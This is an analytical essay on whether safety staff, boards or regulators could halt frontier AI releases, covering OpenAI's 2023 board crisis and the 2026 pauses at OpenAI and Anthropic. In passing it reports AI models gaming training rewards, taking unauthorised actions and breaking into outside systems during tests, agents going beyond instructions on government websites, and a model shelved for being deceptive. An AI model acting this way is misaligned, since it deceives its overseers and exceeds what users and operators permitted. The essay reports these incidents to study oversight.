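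Several witnesses said the board heard about important decisions late. Robertson and Lopatto report that Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. In testimony covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them.

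Murati's testimony came closest to describing a dispute over a release. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that this was untrue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its top lawyer, and found that his account didn't match Altman's.

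The model was GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, told the jury that no board should tolerate such conduct, but he was assuming that it had happened. Sutskever had included the episode in a memo to the directors, but he said under oath that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. Murati testified under oath about what Altman told her, but the claim that the model skipped the review remains an allegation.

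### Why a valid power failed

Some of the board's evidence was weak. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says the outside directors asked him for screenshots, and that he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He hadn't checked her stories with the other people in them because it "didn't occur" to him, and he says he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

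Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that at the trial Sutskever stood by his description of a "consistent pattern of lying". He isn't a neutral witness, because he now runs a rival company, still owns a stake in OpenAI and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Murati also runs an AI company, and she had supplied evidence against Altman before working to bring him back. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field thought her exhibits mostly made her own story more confusing.

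The discussions were kept secret because Sutskever believed that Altman would find a way to make them disappear if he learned of them. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Because of the secrecy, the directors hadn't prepared the staff, Microsoft or even their own interim chief executive. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way", but more than 700 of them did.

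On the weekend after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its collapse would betray the mission. Toner replied that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine that being true in extreme circumstances, but was sure it was not true in these.

Toner's reply makes sense in theory, since a charity meant to protect humanity shouldn't keep a dangerous company alive regardless of the harm. But if OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, which already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. The work might have stopped for a few months while they moved. After that, a board with ordinary duties to shareholders would have overseen it, and the nonprofit would have had no say.

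The directors looked for another way to keep control. Sutskever recalls a call that weekend about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He doesn't know which side first suggested it. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Even a merger might not have kept the staff, since most of them wanted Altman.

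Nobody could legally dismiss the directors, and they had used the strongest power a board has. It failed because the company depended on employees who could leave for another employer that was ready to take them. The directors might have done better with a full inquiry, a few examples they could publish and a successor who agreed with them. A smaller step might also have been easier to defend, such as ordering the company to hold GPT-4 Turbo until somebody confirmed that its safety review was complete. 700 people were very unlikely to resign over a delay of a few days. OpenAI's safety committee now has explicit power to delay a release.

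### GPT-4 in India

By late 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board responsible for approving major models before release. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests in the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that some Bing results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board had approved them later.

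OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of the missing approval by accident. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, whose account draws on insiders according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, wrote that an employee raised it with one of the outside directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it in the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors around the same time that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

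According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the episode in India was one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. The tests mattered to the directors because a safety rule had failed and the chief executive hadn't told them. No one has shown that the tests hurt anybody.

The joint board had a formal right to approve the launch, but Microsoft ran the computers and could put the model into Bing without that approval. OpenAI could have sent Microsoft an unreleased model only for internal testing, with a technical lock on public use until the joint board had signed, much as a drug factory keeps a batch in its warehouse until it is signed off. Kokotajlo also said that the joint board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the tests. If that is right, the joint board had a second chance to use its power and didn't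 use it.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could talk as well as write, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. It was the first major launch on which staff used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then a few months old. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a date the company's leaders had already chosen. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and that "we basically failed at the process".

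OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to finish the tests, but conceded that this wasn't the best way to work and that the company was rethinking its approach.

The two sides mostly agree about the timetable but disagree about whether it made the tests worse. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their work, and that a later analysis found that the model exceeded an internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's own report, published in August, rated the model medium for persuasion, a level at which its rules allowed release. Outsiders can't tell whether the later analysis wouldn't have changed the decision or the staff's standard differed from the one used in the published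 report.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, made a more serious claim in a lawsuit filed in August 2025. They allege that Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google and personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. If the allegation about Altman were proved, it would be a clear example of a chief executive overriding safety staff on a release. It would not have broken the framework, which left the decision to OpenAI's leadership.

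The testers learned of the launch date before they had any results. They could influence it only by reporting to the people who had set it, so they would have needed very bad results to win a delay. A one-week test can also miss problems that a four-week test would find, which makes very bad results less likely. A rule against announcing a launch date before the tests are complete would have helped the testers more than another adviser.

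### The computing power promised to the superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI created a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

The promise covered a fifth of the chips OpenAI had secured by the day of the announcement, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company added more. For example, if a company had secured 1,000 chips by that day and had 5,000 a year later, the promised 200 would be only 4% of the new total. OpenAI never explained publicly how it would count the fifth, so it is also unclear whether the team would get those chips for all four years or a fixed amount of chip time to use within four years.

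Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team didn't get even the smaller amount. Half a dozen anonymous sources told the magazine that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Leike publicly confirmed part of this account after resigning that month, writing that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time.

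Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then published a longer defence of the company's approach to safety. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Sutskever had resigned the same week, but he testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

Leike didn't control the chips and had no right to enforce the promise, so he could only ask, complain or leave. His departure attracted attention, and less than two weeks later OpenAI announced the first version of its board's safety committee, although the company didn't link the two events. OpenAI also lost Leike to its rival Anthropic, but none of this gave his former team the promised chips.

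Speaking out could also cost employees money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. Kokotajlo refused and expected to lose about $1.7 million. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause, which the company then dropped. The possibility of losing equity may still have kept employees who had signed before then from speaking out.

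Campbell's team, which studied OpenAI's readiness for more powerful AI, ended later in 2024. The company offered its members other jobs. Campbell testified that she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company.

### Anthropic holds back its first Claude

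Anthropic had a working version of Claude, its first chatbot, in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months. He said the company wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was and didn't want to start a race.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Amodei said Anthropic could arguably have "seize[d] the ChatGPT moment", and that waiting had "real commercial consequences". He gave no figure, and nobody can confidently calculate one, because Claude might have attracted far fewer users than ChatGPT did. It is still fair to call the delay expensive, since ChatGPT's early lead made OpenAI the best-known AI company in the world.

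Amodei says "we" when he describes the decision to wait, while Time magazine's 2024 profile presented it as his own. Either way, management made the choice, and no public account mentions a safety officer having to force the delay. Anthropic was then about a year and a half old, with no product on sale and no public shareholders. A six-month delay to a new model would be far harder to defend there today.

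The delay put off the race by a few months at best, because ChatGPT started it anyway. Amodei thinks the delay also shaped Anthropic's culture, which is plausible but hard to test.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back played a small part in OpenAI's crisis. In October 2023, Toner cowrote a paper that praised the decision and contrasted it with the rush that followed ChatGPT. Sutskever testified that he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish this. He discussed her possible removal with Altman and at one point supported it. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

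### Who knew, and what they could threaten

| Case | Who might have stopped or slowed it | When they found out | What they could threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's conduct | OpenAI's outside directors | Over several months, partly through Sutskever and Murati | Dismissal |
| GPT-4 in India | The joint safety board and OpenAI's directors | After the tests had begun | Refusing approval for a wider launch, or dismissing Altman |
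| GPT-4o | The staff who tested it | In the last week or so before the launch | A critical report to the leaders who had set the date |
| Superalignment's chips | Sutskever and Leike | Each time OpenAI turned down a request | Resignation |
| The first Claude | Anthropic's own leaders | Months before a likely release | Nothing, since the decision was theirs |

OpenAI's directors were usually the last to hear about releases. The employee in the hallway knew about the launch in India before the director did, and Toner learned about ChatGPT no sooner than anyone on Twitter could have. A director who finds out after a launch can complain or try to dismiss someone, but can no longer ask for another week of tests. A rule that the board must be told about every planned release at least two weeks ahead would have burdened OpenAI very little.

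The most effective threat in these cases was mass resignation, which employees used to restore a chief executive. Safety researchers mostly left alone or in small groups, over months, and OpenAI could carry on without them. They might have had more influence if a few dozen hard-to-replace employees had agreed beforehand on what would make them leave. Such an agreement would be difficult to organise, particularly among colleagues with shares to sell.

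## The delays and pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began announcing their own delays, so outsiders no longer had to wait for a resignation or a lawsuit to learn of them. But in these announcements the companies rarely identify who made the decision, and they never describe a case in which the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

| When | What stopped | Why | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
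| April | General release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability | Anthropic released a model of the same class on June 9 |
| June 12 | All access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | US export controls | Access returned on July 1 |
| Summer | Some of OpenAI's training and internal use | A security incident, and the hacking ability of a new model, Astra | Training resumed after two weeks, but the largest run was still on hold on August 18 |
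| Summer | Some of Anthropic's training and testing | Unauthorised actions by its models | Most training had resumed by August 31 |
| Late September | Training of OpenAI's latest models | Its agents' behaviour on government websites | OpenAI promised to resume once it had more safeguards |
| September 28 | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
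| November 30 (announced) | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | A decision to raise safety standards | Anthropic plans to start in January at the earliest |

### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic therefore had reason for caution, though outsiders couldn't tell how much damage a general release would have done.

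Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) called this an unusual stance for a company valued at around $380 billion and reportedly preparing to sell shares, but suggested it could pay off in the long run. A restricted release also disrupts the business less than a pause in training, because some organisations can use the model while researchers start on the next one.

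Anthropic's trustees may have influenced the decision, but they had no vote on an ordinary release and could only try to persuade management.

In the same month, Anthropic's security team directed the whole company towards strengthening its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning for a while, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

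This is a rare account of a specialist team interrupting commercial work on a large scale. The criteria for returning gave the interruption a clear end, which several of the year's other pauses lacked. But 150 engineers probably couldn't have changed jobs without the chief executive's agreement, and Anthropic doesn't mention anyone resisting. The episode shows that the team had influence, but not that it could have interrupted the work over the chief executive's objections.

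Anthropic had made smaller stops too. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks models train on) for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after fixing them.

Even so, some flawed environments stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms. The power to dismiss a warning can matter as much as the power to stop training. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

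### A stop that management opposed

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later, it had to withdraw both Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1 (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to use a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

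Whether or not the order was wise, the department in effect exercised a right to halt. Customers lost access to models already on sale for more than two weeks, although management wanted to keep selling them. The department could do this because, unlike any internal safety officer, it didn't depend on Anthropic for its budget or its staff's careers.

### Two companies pause training in the summer

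On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

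On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security and monitoring. It cited the results for Astra and a recent incident in which its models broke into another company's systems during a test. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tried smaller ones.

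The pause is the year's best evidence that a written rule can matter. Fortune (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, before anyone knew which model it would delay. OpenAI acted within a day of getting the results for Astra.

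The two-week pause seems to have gone further than the framework required, because it covered OpenAI's latest models, not only Astra. OpenAI also decided for itself that it could not rule out the Critical level. It cites expert assessments but does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety or the board's safety committee in either announcement.

OpenAI gives no total cost, but it says its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a job keeps 1,000 chips busy running a model, monitoring it takes roughly another 200. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra use of computing power lasts as long as the monitoring does.

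OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the first warning. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, the pause had not solved every problem with the model's behaviour.

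Anthropic paused some work that same summer but told the public later. After its models took unauthorised actions during security tests, it stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, when the company published its account, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

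On August 19, Axios reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause followed incidents it disclosed on July 30, so the pause was probably still under way or had just ended. The company may have meant that it didn't need such a broad pause. But anyone who relied on that remark would have thought Anthropic was carrying on as normal, so a company's silence about a pause is poor evidence that nobody there has stopped anything.

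Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares that summer, and OpenAI was reportedly doing the same, so both were willing to admit to a pause when they wanted to impress investors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). His objection is reasonable, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

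### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later, it paused again, this time halting training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. It did not say who would judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

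The following Monday, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model was more deceptive than OpenAI could accept and too willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is the closest public parallel to the dispute over Heron. A commercial launch was approaching, the tests went badly, the head of safety had an explanation, and the model stayed inside the company. But nobody has published what happened between the tests and the announcement. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) credits researchers with raising the concerns. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it, since OpenAI's rules left it to the company's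 leadership.

Jain might have spent a week persuading a reluctant Sam Altman, or Altman might have agreed within minutes. Altman's public position makes quick agreement a little more likely. Earlier that month, he had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

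Cancelling the release was embarrassing because OpenAI was about to hold DevDay, its event for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had released two other GPT-6 models the week before. GPT-6 Astra was so popular that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Since OpenAI couldn't serve all its customers, it lost less by postponing another product.

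The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model while fixing the problems testers had found, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a few weeks longer for the next Astra than OpenAI had planned. A company is much more likely to give a safety officer a few weeks to repair a model than to abandon the model at the officer's request.

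Jackson thought OpenAI deserved credit but should not have been the one to decide. He argued that its competitors might use the delay to get ahead and that the public should not have to rely on companies' good intentions. As far as anyone knows, nobody forced OpenAI to stop the one model it stopped, so it could have released it instead.

### Anthropic postpones its next model

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing AI development that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused general releases. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) correctly described a delay in training. The next model will probably come out later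 as a result, but Anthropic didn't withdraw any model or promise to hold back the ones it had already trained.

Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to bring alignment and security up to a higher standard before training its next generation of models, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

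*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend its six-week delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves could slow Anthropic down for longer than the delay itself.

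Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" on the delay, without naming the safety officer, the board or the trust. He also cited no rule that required it. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so management probably chose the delay without the policy requiring it. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept some delay, but it is no evidence that anyone else could have forced them to.

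Outsiders also can't tell how much work stopped. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use its chips for the next phase of their training anyway. Another reader replied that faking a delay after such a public promise would be risky because an employee might expose it.

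Anthropic could answer the question better through the outside evaluators it has begun working with, who have access similar to that of employees. If they are allowed to see the plans for training runs, they could check whether the run would have started in November and whether Anthropic used the chips for other work instead. They could also find out who first proposed the delay.

### Did investors reward the delay?

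Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei published the essay. Nolan reports that they rose roughly 7% when the market opened that day. A 7% rise would have been worth about $90 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. If investors were paying that much for six weeks of caution, safety and shareholder interests would conflict much less than they seem to.

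More likely, other news also moved the price. Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. But investors who believed the rumours might have decided that Anthropic's technology was more valuable than they had thought. The market was closed all weekend, so Monday's opening price reflected both the rumours and the essay.

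Newly listed shares also move a lot without any news. If Anthropic's daily price changes followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%, the price would rise or fall by at least 7% on about one day in six. The reported 7% is also only the change at the opening, when prices can be especially volatile.

Even if the delay itself did raise the price, safety might not be the reason. Investors might have concluded that a company willing to wait must be confident of its lead. They might also have noticed that OpenAI was slowing down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn. If that is right, Anthropic would lose fewer customers by delaying, as when both companies pause in the Heron example.

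One announcement by one newly listed company is not enough to show whether investors reward caution. A researcher would need many such announcements, and would compare each company's share price with those of similar companies on the same day, excluding days with other important news.

Some investors also seem to dislike talk of danger. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, though another investor found the warnings credible. Jackson pointed to signs in September that investors were reacting badly to discussion of unsafe models.

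The timing of the announcement also makes the delay a weaker test. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on November 19 and no longer urgently needed new investors' money. Amodei calls the decision recent but gives no date, so it isn't clear whether the company made it before the sale. Announcing the six-week delay during the sale, when a fall in the price could have cost Anthropic billions, would have shown more willingness to upset shareholders.

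OpenAI isn't publicly listed, but its revenue might show what its delays cost. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing". Its third-quarter revenue was reportedly almost three times that of a year earlier.

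If annualized revenue had kept growing at that rate from $50 billion, it would have reached about $60 billion after two months, and OpenAI would have taken in roughly $800 million more over the period. Shelving the model probably caused only part of this shortfall, because the lack of computing power could also have limited sales and customers may have moved to Anthropic for other reasons. The delay may therefore have been expensive, but flat revenue doesn't prove it.

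### Letters, resignations and a protest

In July, employees of several frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories and strongly supported them. He stressed that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown by the companies.

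Signing the letter took little defiance. Amodei signed it, as did Anthropic cofounders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it within hours. The signatories attached no threat to their request, unlike the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023.

A popular commentator who writes as Roon suggested that the summer pauses were a success for the letter, and asked companies to act before an incident next time. The letter may have made it easier for managers to justify a pause. But both companies had just discovered that their models had broken into other people's systems, which would have been a strong reason to stop even without the letter.

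Some employees went further and resigned. Siddiqui lists resignations and warnings from former researchers among the events that preceded Altman's discussion of a joint pause. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people attended and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

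Amodei's second essay, published eleven days after the protest, proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version. The proposal addresses one of the protesters' main complaints, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the protest was not the only reason for it.

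### What supporters and critics thought of the essays

Amodei's first essay, in September, won support from the leaders of rival companies and led to the customers' lawsuit. The US government's reaction was mixed. President Trump said later that month that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, but according to Amodei, a White House accord later encouraged the industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators.

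The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded to the second essay in detail. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called it a step in the right direction but not a large enough one. In the group's model, the six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by an estimated median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

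Two or three days is only 5% to 7% of six weeks. The two figures differ because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not all its research. Researchers can keep testing ideas and improving their methods during the six weeks, and the next model can benefit from what they learn. A delay can therefore be expensive for the company but do little to slow the technology.

Lifland is more hopeful about waiting periods. The group estimates that waiting 14 days before using each improved model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These estimates depend on an uncertain model and on companies applying the wait to every improvement, including small ones. Lifland would rather stop AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk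 very small would take many years.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that careful work can reduce the risks of today's models, and supports several of his regulatory proposals. But he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

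The commenter who thought OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount gave Anthropic more credit, arguing that moving so many researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice and that a company worried about careless rivals could reasonably refuse to stop alone. After the summer pauses, Gizmodo accused the companies of supporting a slowdown only in words while they continued to train and release models. Both descriptions fit the facts, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time and computing power but kept competing.

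### Did anyone overrule a chief executive?

No public evidence shows that a safety officer, committee or trust stopped a release in 2026 that the chief executive wanted. OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested two delays by May, but its chair testified that nobody had pushed back. The US Department of Commerce is the only body known to have stopped a frontier model over management's objections that year.

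Staff and existing rules shaped what management was willing to do, so the chief executives did not choose every delay on their own. OpenAI had committed in advance to act if a model like Astra appeared. Researchers' test results seem to have been decisive for GPT-6.1 Astra, and without Jain's team, Altman might not have known how deceptive the model was. At Anthropic, the security team directed the April effort.

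The chief executives were unusually receptive to delays in autumn 2026. By September, Altman and Amodei had both publicly supported slowing down, and both of their companies had just had embarrassing incidents. A head of safety who asked for a delay then had a far easier task than one facing a chief executive determined to launch. If the chief executive and the head of safety both supported a delay, it doesn't show which of them would have prevailed in a disagreement.

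Some disagreements may also have stayed secret. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. The company might have been holding it back for safety, or it might not have finished it. Outsiders can't count the delays that companies never announce, or the releases that went ahead after a safety officer objected.

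OpenAI could answer the question for GPT-6.1 Astra by disclosing when the Safety Advisory Group first saw the test results, what the group recommended, and whether Altman still planned to release the model at that point. None of this would help a criminal use the model. If the records showed that Altman had wanted to launch and that Jain or the safety committee had stopped him, they would provide the example missing from the public evidence.
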